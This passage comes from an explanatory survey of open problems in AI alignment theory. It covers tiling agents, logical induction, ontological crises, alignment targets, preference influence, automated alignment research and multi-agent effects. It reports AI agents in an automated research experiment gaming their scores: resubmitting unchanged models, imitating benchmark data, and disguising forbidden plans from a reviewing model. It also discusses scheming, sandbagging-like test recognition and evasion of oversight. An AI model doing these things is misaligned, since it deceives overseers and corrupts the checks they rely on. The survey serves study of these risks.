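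Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite sequence of theories in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor that uses the next, so the rewrites can go on indefinitely. This trust covers only claims that a computer could check for any given moment, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". The claim that somebody will eventually press a button doesn't have this form. The method extends to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, but only if a program can calculate the agent's expected rewards exactly, which is a severe restriction for an agent that acts in the physical world.

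Designers could instead forbid the agent from rewriting some parts of its code, such as the part that checks proofs. The agent would then have less to prove about its successors, but it could never improve those parts.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues built a system on this idea, but almost the same procrastination paradox arises in it.

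Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, obtained more positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They first needed a decision theory that doesn't recommend its own replacement, and the usual ones fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

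0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying is a pure loss, so an ordinary agent refuses. Given the chance before the flip, it would rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory has no reason to rewrite itself, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, an agent using a simple version of this theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume, for example, that rewards depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, and that each modification changes only one of the agent's responses. The most demanding assumption is that the agent rates its future choice at least as highly without knowing what it will be as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know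 the move. A short online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to replace this assumption with an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns.

The theorem rules out a preference for change, but an agent indifferent between keeping and removing its safeguards might still remove them. It also applies to any utility function, so it would help a bad goal survive as much as a good one. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and don't expect them to guide practice yet.

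### Logical induction

An agent studying its successor's code may have the whole program and still not have time to work out what the program will do. Textbook probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a standard for good beliefs in this situation. It describes a market where programs trade shares in mathematical statements while a separate process proves more and more theorems. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price on a given day is the probability that the market assigns to the statement. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

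Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in claims that certain distant digits of π are 7, and about a tenth of these claims turn out to be true. A trader that sells one share in each claim earns an average of 20 cents per share. After 1,000 claims it is about $200 ahead, and its profits keep growing. A logical inductor can't keep mispricing the claims this way, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. The same applies to any other pattern that a fast program could exploit.

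Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor has several good properties:

- The price of each statement settles down, and the settled prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the market learns to price them near $1, possibly long before anyone has proved them.
- The market comes to trust its own later prices. If it expects that a statement will be priced above 80 cents next year, it learns to price it at roughly 80 cents or more now.

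The last property is a kind of trust in a better-informed successor. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the market never has to prove that its later prices will be right.

An algorithm can produce such a market by considering more and more traders and finding prices at which they can't profit, but it is far too slow to be useful. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no date by which the prices must be good. This is a problem when deciding whether to deploy a successor, because the market's prices improve through many small losing bets, while people who deploy a dangerous successor may not get a second chance.

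Logical induction also doesn't yet fit the decision theory above. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and as Demski and colleagues explain, the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything. The agent also can't assign a probability to being in its own current state of belief, which it needs to do to plan for that state. At any time the market has priced only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices would be far too long to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, in unpublished work, that deals with this second problem. Nobody has yet proved that an agent reasoning in this way would leave itself unmodified.

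### When a better theory has no place for the goal

An agent can also lose its goal without changing any code, by learning that the world doesn't contain the things the goal refers to. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the collection of objects and states in an agent's model of the world.

The designers of the imaginary diamond vault might define a diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, in a model where atoms are the smallest things. Suppose the AI system then adopts a better model of physics, which describes the world as quantum fields and has no variable for a carbon atom. The goal is still stored in the system, but it no longer refers to anything in the model the system uses to plan.

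De Blanc looked for an automatic way to translate between small models with a finite number of states. His method matches states of the new model to states of the old one, or to mixtures of them, in the way that best preserves the old model's predictions. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that match it.

Suppose a waterworks agent's old model has only clean water, worth 1, and dirty water, worth 0. Clean water passes a test for bacteria 90% of the time, and dirty water passes 10% of the time. The new model adds a state in which water passes half the time. An equal mixture of clean and dirty water would do the same, since

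0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

so the agent values the new state at 0.5. That seems reasonable. But suppose the new model also has a state for water that contains lead. This water passes the bacteria test 90% of the time, so the translation treats it as clean and gives it the full value of 1. The method preserves what the old model predicted, and nothing in those predictions records that people wanted clean water for the sake of their health.

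### Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism

*Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, studies which concepts can be translated reliably. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain those observations with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if each part of the observed system is enough to determine it and the parts are independent of each other once it is known.

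The temperature of a well-mixed tank of water is approximately natural. A sample from either end is enough to measure it. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one sample by examining the molecules in the other.

Let N be a latent in the first agent's model that either sample alone determines, and let M be whatever the second agent uses to explain the samples, so that they are independent given M. Then, given M, the value of N computed from the first sample is independent of the value computed from the second. But these values are the same, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. M therefore determines N, which means that the second agent's model contains the first agent's concept, perhaps under another description. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

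This is encouraging for goals about things like temperature. It helps less with a goal such as a fair price for water, because there may be no set of observations that are each enough to determine what is fair. The theorem also requires the two agents' predictions to agree, but an agent usually adopts a new physics because it predicts something different. The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it inside a trained network.

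Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, starts from the fact that an embedded agent can't have an exact model of its world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave open whatever the agent can't model. The agent chooses the action whose expected value is highest in the worst case. Suppose a new treatment is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the agent knows only that its chance of working is between 30% and 90%. Its expected value is 3 in the worst case, so the agent prefers an old treatment that is certain to be worth 4. If the agent learns that the chance is at least 50%, the worst case rises to 5 and it switches to the new treatment.

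*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves upper bounds on how much such an agent loses while it learns. The bounds hold even if an adversary chooses among the permitted distributions at every step, so the agent's hypothesis must be correct but can be incomplete. The paper does not address how much computing power the agent would need. Choosing by the worst case also gives little guidance when the range of permitted distributions is very wide, as it might be for a thirty-year economic plan.

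Kosoy has also applied the framework to goals. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's goal concerns which computations the universe runs, whatever the universe is made of, so the goal needn't change when the agent's theory of physics does. However, the original version can't treat running an additional computation as bad in itself, so an agent could not object to a detailed simulation of somebody in pain. People would also have to state what they want in terms of computations, and nobody knows how to do that for things like clean water.

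### AI systems that help to build their successors

Today's AI agents are trained networks and don't search for proofs before they act. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised this objection to the work on Löb's theorem, noting that AI's recent success had come from moving away from logic towards statistical learning. It added that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed prior probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

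Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world but consider it natural for reasoning about a successor's source code. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2014, because a language model's code is short and its behavior depends mostly on billions of learned numbers. Their other reply still applies: the procrastination paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, even if nothing is proved.

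The question of successors has also become practical. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it added that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure is uncertain. Its documentation for two of its 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, mentions "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun", but note that AI systems probably already improve the training data for the next generation.

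A model can write code for its successor without choosing the successor's goals, and staff at AI companies still decide what to train their models to do. But a model that prepares training data or grades answers can influence the goals its successor learns, even by accident. A model trying to pass on its own goals would face the same alignment problem as its developers, because it would have to instil those goals through training rather than copy them directly.

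Developers rely on tests to decide whether a new version is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. It shows that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, using an argument like those for the halting problem. A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

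Practical gates avoid this by testing a limited number of updates for a limited time, which can let them measure the test score exactly. Moser and colleagues show that the score can still rise with every update while the system gets worse. For example, a benchmark might have ten tasks and count only answers that arrive before a time limit. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task that it used to solve too slowly, but unable to solve another that it also used to solve too slowly. The score rises by one each time, although the system can solve one fewer task.

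| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks failed | Benchmark score | Tasks solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The loss in the example lies beyond the time limit. Nothing in the example is deceptive, and every version has the same goals. Moser and colleagues suggest testing occasionally with a much longer limit, which would reveal the problem here. That works if a longer limit means an hour of computing instead of a minute. But if an update makes an agent's economic plans look better after one year and turn out worse after thirty, the longer test has to run for thirty years.

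Gumbau Mezquita claims more generally that, for any limited checking method that doesn't reject correct evidence, there is some sequence of changes the method will approve at every stage while the system keeps violating the safety property. Both results concern what could happen, not how likely a real series of models is to drift this way. Both also assume fully automatic checking. A gate that consults people falls outside the theorems of Moser and colleagues, but consulting people helps only if they can tell a better successor from a worse one.

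## What to align a system to when people cannot judge the outcome

Keeping an agent's goals unchanged through every upgrade helps only if those goals are good. For the waterworks they are easy to state, because everyone in the city wants clean water. Suppose instead that a government asks a superhuman agent to write and carry out a thirty-year economic plan, and nobody can foresee most of the plan's effects. People can't say whether they want effects they have never thought of, so it isn't clear what the agent would have to do to be aligned with them.

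### Six candidate targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. The table applies each one to the plan.

| Target | What the agent does | The difficulty with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What people tell it to do | Told to raise average income, it might persuade the poorest people to emigrate. |
| Expressed intentions | What people mean by their instructions | It knows not to drive out the poor, but the government had no intentions about effects it never imagined. |
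| Revealed preferences | What people's behaviour shows they prefer | Nobody has ever chosen between economies like the ones the plan could produce. |
| Informed preferences | What people would want if they were rational and informed | The agent has to work out what they would want, and nobody can check its answer. |
| Interests | What is objectively good for people | The plan will help some people at the expense of others. |
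| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society sees it | People disagree about what is fair, and somebody has to choose. |

People state their instructions and intentions, so they can check whether the agent understood them, but neither covers effects nobody thought of. The other four targets can cover such effects only if the agent infers what people have never said or shown.

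In practice, developers rely heavily on preferences. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that people have adjusted to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little all their lives may come to accept having little. A plan that gave everyone what they asked for might therefore give the poorest people the least.

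A well-informed person can still have harmful preferences. Interests are a safer guide, but stealing can be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours principles that combine several targets, such as following people's directions unless this would harm others. That would suit a household robot, but an agent carrying out a plan with effects that only it can foresee would have to judge for itself which of those effects count as harm.

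### Learning what people want from what they do

Developers could instead leave the goal open and have the agent learn it by watching people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as what researchers now call an assistance game, the framework behind the off-switch game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what she wants. Only she knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. If it sees her making coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

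Suppose she needs office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she likes staples very slightly better. By making two staples, she would show the robot only that θ is below 0.5. If it considered all values between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start, its average estimate would now be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth

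90 × 0.51 = 45.9

If she makes one of each, her own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 50. So the action that would be best without the robot is not always the best way to teach it.

This works only if the robot interprets her choice correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The robot therefore needs a theory of how she chooses, and that theory has to account for bad choices, because real people make them.

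*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes. A man who spends his whole wage every month may care little about his old age and be planning well, or he may want a comfortable old age and be planning badly. An AI system writing an economic plan for him should abolish compulsory pensions if it believes the first, and raise them if it believes the second.

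An AI system can't tell whether a person wanted what he chose or made a mistake just by watching him in more situations, because either explanation can be adjusted to fit anything he does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. One very simple explanation is that people never make mistakes and always want what they choose. The system needs assumptions that it can't get from observation alone, for example that people who regret a choice usually made a mistake.

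Most people share many of these assumptions, and language models can learn them from human writing, which may be enough in the case of pensions. But assistance games also assume that the human knows θ, and a government doesn't know what it wants from an economy that nobody has imagined.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a target for this situation called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This is clearly right in simple cases. For example, someone about to drink from a polluted tap would refuse the water if she knew it was polluted. But understanding the effects of a more capable system's plan might take her years of study, and the study could change what she cares about.

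One objection is that nobody has specified the idealisation. The order in which someone reads the best arguments for equality and the best arguments for liberty may change what they conclude. They end up equally well informed either way, so "if they knew more" doesn't determine which conclusion counts. Whoever designs the procedure has to make that choice, which is itself a value judgement.

Different people's views might also move further apart as they learn more. Yudkowsky proposed that the system act only where their extrapolated wishes agree. This makes sense for an agent that can leave things alone, but an agent running an economy has to set a tax rate, and even keeping the present rate favours some people over others.

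### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether any target would work if the gap in capability were wide enough. He imagines humans who faithfully do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. He assumes the alignment succeeds technically and looks at what the ants get, for instance when a fungus starts to kill their colonies.

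| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and the colonies collapse. |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters and release them beside the colonies. |
| Study anything, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus and do nothing about it. |
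| Give the ants information | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection. |
| Take actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal. |
| Anything that doesn't alter the ant hills | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who can never settle anywhere else. |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues about whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. |

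If the ants' own concepts limit what the humans may do, the ants lose most of the help that humans could give. The ants may get much more if humans work out what the ants would want, but then humans are making the decisions. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature.

People can learn far more than ants, but Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident that they can eventually understand almost everything, and points to how poorly they still grasp quantum physics after a century. Still, the analogy seems too pessimistic about many tasks. A patient can want a cure without understanding the drug, and can tell whether she has recovered. People can choose the goal and leave the means to the system as long as they can recognise success, which would be hard with the thirty-year plan.

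Conitzer allows that people might also settle for less. A government could approve only plans it understands and accept slower growth. It could also hope that there are objective moral facts and that a superintelligent system would discover them, but people might not like what it discovered. In Conitzer's example, the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out in favour of a society of lizards.

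### When the system changes what people want

All these targets become harder to use if the system influences the people it serves. Suppose the system can choose between two plans. The first keeps people involved in politics, and they would score it 7 out of 10 both now and in thirty years. The second gradually accustoms them to leaving decisions to the system. They would score it 3 now but 9 in thirty years, because their values would have changed. A system that aims for approval in thirty years picks the second plan.

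Judging both plans by present values avoids this, but it can lock those values in. A government that judged its plans this way in 1900 would have locked in that era's views about women. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either permitted influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious.

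The influence needn't be deliberate or dishonest. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people who took advice from truthful systems that never coerced them. The systems could still change people's goals drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations were very simple, so they show a possible mechanism but don't predict how large the effect would be. Mitelut and colleagues want developers to make preserving people's ability to direct their own future a separate goal, so that a system can't sacrifice it for satisfaction. They also expect that AI systems will increasingly have to measure this ability, which would leave people relying on a system to tell them how much control they had lost to it.

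### Conflicting preferences and fair procedures

Even fixed and well-understood preferences may not determine a collective choice. Suppose three voters rank three versions of the plan, one that prioritizes growth, one equality and one nature.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Growth | Equality | Nature |
| Ben | Equality | Nature | Growth |
| Chloe | Nature | Growth | Equality |

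Ana and Chloe prefer growth to equality, Ana and Ben prefer equality to nature, and Ben and Chloe prefer nature to growth. Each version therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the agent holds a vote between two versions and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The agent can get any result it wants by choosing the order of the votes, without misleading anyone.

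The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two. With three or more options, any such rule must follow one person's preferences.

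An agent could avoid cycles by adding up how strongly people feel, but this gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people make choices and then maximises the sum of their rewards. People who fake a preference have to make choices that are worse for themselves, which reduces their incentive to mislead the robot.

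Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that the target of alignment is not well defined. People disagree about what it should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and AI systems may change what they want. Judging a system by its results does not solve the problem, because almost any bad result can later be described as unintended. Großmann's example is an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It might have seemed perfectly aligned then, even if transformers later caused severe harm.

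This is a strong argument against expecting one complete statement of human values, but a weaker one against partial targets, since almost everyone would agree that an agent that poisons the water supply is misaligned. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives.

Another reply, from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling in 2025, is that people who disagree about values could still agree on a fair way to choose principles. An earlier paper by Gabriel considers several ways to do this. People could look for principles that they all accept for different reasons, as many do with human rights. They could ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could discuss the question and vote.

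Großmann answers that this only moves the problem to defining a fair procedure. That still helps, because people can accept a procedure even when they dislike its result, as losing parties often do after an election. A bigger difficulty is that people may agree on a principle's wording but not its meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found wide support for principles such as fairness and privacy, but large differences in how their authors understood them. Voters can usually discover such differences when they see a principle in practice, but under the thirty-year plan they might not be able to tell whether the agent had applied it as they meant.

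### Contesting decisions that nobody can follow

A fair procedure also needs some way for people to object to a decision after they have authorised it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that existing institutions depend on rough equality of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. He separates two ways in which people can fail to follow a decision:

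- Opacity means that they can't see the reasoning. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure would solve that problem.
- Incomprehensibility means that they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Better tools for looking inside an AI system wouldn't solve this.

People already accept some decisions they can't follow when the decision-maker has a good record. Few voters understand monetary policy, but they can see whether prices are rising. Legislators can question the central bank's governor and appoint a new one when the term ends. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that a wide capability gap weakens them all at once, because each requires people to judge performance independently. The agent may also influence the measures people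 use to judge it, and a thirty-year plan has no record of results until much of it is irreversible.

Good results wouldn't fully answer the objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a benevolent agent that nobody can effectively challenge still dominates the people it serves. Rost thinks institutional design could help limit what such an agent has authority over and keep society running if the agent fails. But he thinks new political theory is needed to deal with domination and with reasons that people can't understand.

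People can contest some decisions without understanding them. Voters can remove a government because they are worse off, whatever the experts say. To give people the same power over the plan, the government could approve it five years at a time and rule out steps that the next government couldn't undo. The agent would have to accept being overruled, and people would sometimes reject good policies whose benefits arrive late. Harm that becomes visible only after twenty years would still go unnoticed in the early reviews.

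People could also ask other AI systems to examine the plan, much as a patient who suspects a surgeon of negligence asks another surgeon. Rost assumes a single superintelligent agent and acknowledges that several agents checking one another could change some of his conclusions. Such checking would require agents that don't share blind spots and have no reason to protect one another. People would also need a way to decide between the agents when they disagreed.

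## Which gaps are most pressing

Researchers can't close every gap in the theory at once, so they have to decide where to start. Four questions help to show how urgent a gap is:

1. Do other guarantees depend on closing it?
2. Does it matter before systems far exceed their overseers, or only afterwards?
3. Can people check progress on it now?
4. Can they safely hand the work to AI systems?

A "no" to the last question makes a gap more urgent, because people have to do the work themselves if AI systems can't do it safely. When AI systems can, people can leave much of the work until those systems are better at it. Most of the answers in the table are judgements rather than findings.

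| Gap | Do other guarantees depend on it? | When does it matter? | Can people check progress now? | Can AI systems safely do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a system that models its controller | Partly. Control is the fallback if alignment fails. | Already | Partly, in staged contests with current models | They can build and attack defences, but people must decide which are good enough. |
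| Oversight without a trusted prover | Yes. Training and testing both need a sound judge. | Already, in fields such as mathematics without formal proofs | Yes for theorems, partly for experiments | They can prove theorems, but people must decide whether human judgement meets the conditions. |
| The step from equilibrium to trained behaviour | Yes, for debate and similar methods | As soon as developers rely on those methods | Yes, on tasks with known answers | Mostly |
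| Prediction of generalisation | Yes, nearly all of them | Already, since models can recognise tests | Yes, across small capability gaps | They can run experiments, but people must judge whether the results carry over. |
| Explanation of internals | Few do, but it could replace several | Mostly later, when good behaviour is weak evidence | Yes, by comparing estimates with sampling | Mostly, once people have defined what to estimate |
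| Stability across successors | Yes, for every later system | Increasingly, as models help to build other models | Yes for theorems, only slowly for a real series of models | Not the decision to approve a successor |
| Choice of target | Yes, though narrow targets will do for a while | Mostly later | Hardly | No. A system would be helping to choose its own goals. |
| Guarantees for many interacting systems | Yes. Guarantees for single systems may not carry over. | Already | Partly, in simulations | They can run the simulations, but people must judge how realistic they are. |

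On these answers, the most pressing gap is in predicting how models generalise from their training. Developers who could predict this would know how far to trust a safety test, a weak supervisor's labels or a model that helps to train its successor. Researchers can also start now, by making predictions about small capability gaps and testing them.

The second most pressing gaps are in the theory of oversight without a trusted prover and the theory connecting equilibrium strategies to the behaviour training produces. A theorem about the best strategy in a debate is useful only if training finds that strategy. Gaps in the theory of control and of many interacting systems rank third. Both areas already present problems, but engineers can reduce these in current systems by ordinary testing while the theory is missing.

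Explaining internals ranks lower because few other results depend on it. It is still a good backup because it could succeed even if every behavioural method fails. Someone who expected it to succeed should rank it first, since a full explanation of a network would also predict how it generalises. Stability across successors overlaps with generalisation because current models could pass on their goals only through training. The choice of target ranks last because overseers can avoid much of the problem for now by giving agents narrow goals and keeping decisions reversible.

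This order depends on how fast AI advances. If superintelligence arrived within a year, the gaps that matter later would matter almost at once.

### Alignment research by AI systems

People can hand over more of this work when they can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, published in August, on ten problems that already have benchmarks. The problems include deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief.

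For each problem, the researchers chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Four AI agents surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions.

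The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore get 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if there is no improvement on any one benchmark. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. Requiring improvement on every benchmark matters because methods tuned on a single one didn't generalise.

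The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents knew nothing about. The improvements held for models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all audits in which another model generated new scenarios.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average it took them 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the people had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 runs that started from a human idea did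 about as well as 30 that didn't.

The methods made the models worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them, according to an appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The experiment rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's abilities, but the check used so few test questions that it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

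Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that would.

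The test closest to the main problem of supervising a stronger system used Claude Sonnet 5 to make training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, the score covered only the ten chosen problems, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning.

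### Research that nobody can score

The experiment worked because people had already decided what to measure, but much alignment research consists of making that decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and whose results people tend to misjudge in consistent ways. One example is judging what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a superhuman agent. Recognising a bus in a picture is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise.

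Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new agents to work on the generation after that. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research, the plan could still produce a convincing estimate that is badly wrong.

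Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss. AI systems will also make some mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

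Combining correct results can also go wrong. Suppose overseers think there is an even chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers then report reassuring results. Each paper would certainly be reassuring if the system were honest, and would be reassuring half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to

1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though every paper reported its results correctly. Agents with the same training are particularly likely to share such an assumption.

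Science usually corrects such errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Alignment researchers can't rely on this process if the experiment that would reveal the error is the release of a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, points out that the important question is whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up capabilities research. Developers can usually test safely whether a model has become more capable, but they have no equally safe way to test whether it would seize power if it could.

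Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This fits the Anthropic experiment, but alignment research doesn't yet have much of the checking that makes science reliable. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim.

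Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail, but they don't show how likely that is or measure whether AI systems' mistakes are harder to find than people's. Their argument is still a good reason to put generalisation and oversight first. To trust agents with research that nobody can score, people would need either to predict how training on easier tasks carries over or to have an oversight method that improves their own judgement. So they would need to make progress on these two gaps before they could safely delegate the hardest parts of the others.

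Researchers can begin to test this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, then seeing which methods help the non-experts judge them. Researchers could also give an agent the early notes from a finished project too recent to be in the agent's training data, then compare the agent's conclusions with the project's findings.

### When safe systems interact

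Even a guarantee for every AI system would leave open how they behave together. Suppose ten cities pump water from the same underground source, and each has an agent that faithfully serves its own city. An extra million litres is worth £1,000 to a city now, but pumping it costs £3,000 in lost water later, which the ten cities share equally. Each agent calculates that its city gains

£1,000 − £300 = £700

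and pumps the water. When all ten do this, each city gains £1,000 and loses £3,000. Every agent made the best choice for its city, whatever the others did, and every city is £2,000 worse off.

Großmann concludes more generally that alignment does not compose, so a group whose members are all safe may still be unsafe. In one of the experiments he cites, agents that each had a default opinion conformed to one another until the whole population held the opposite one. In another, organisations made up of models trained on Claude's constitution met their business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on the constitution's ethical principles. In a third, the order in which agents spoke changed the group's decision, although the models and their instructions stayed the same.

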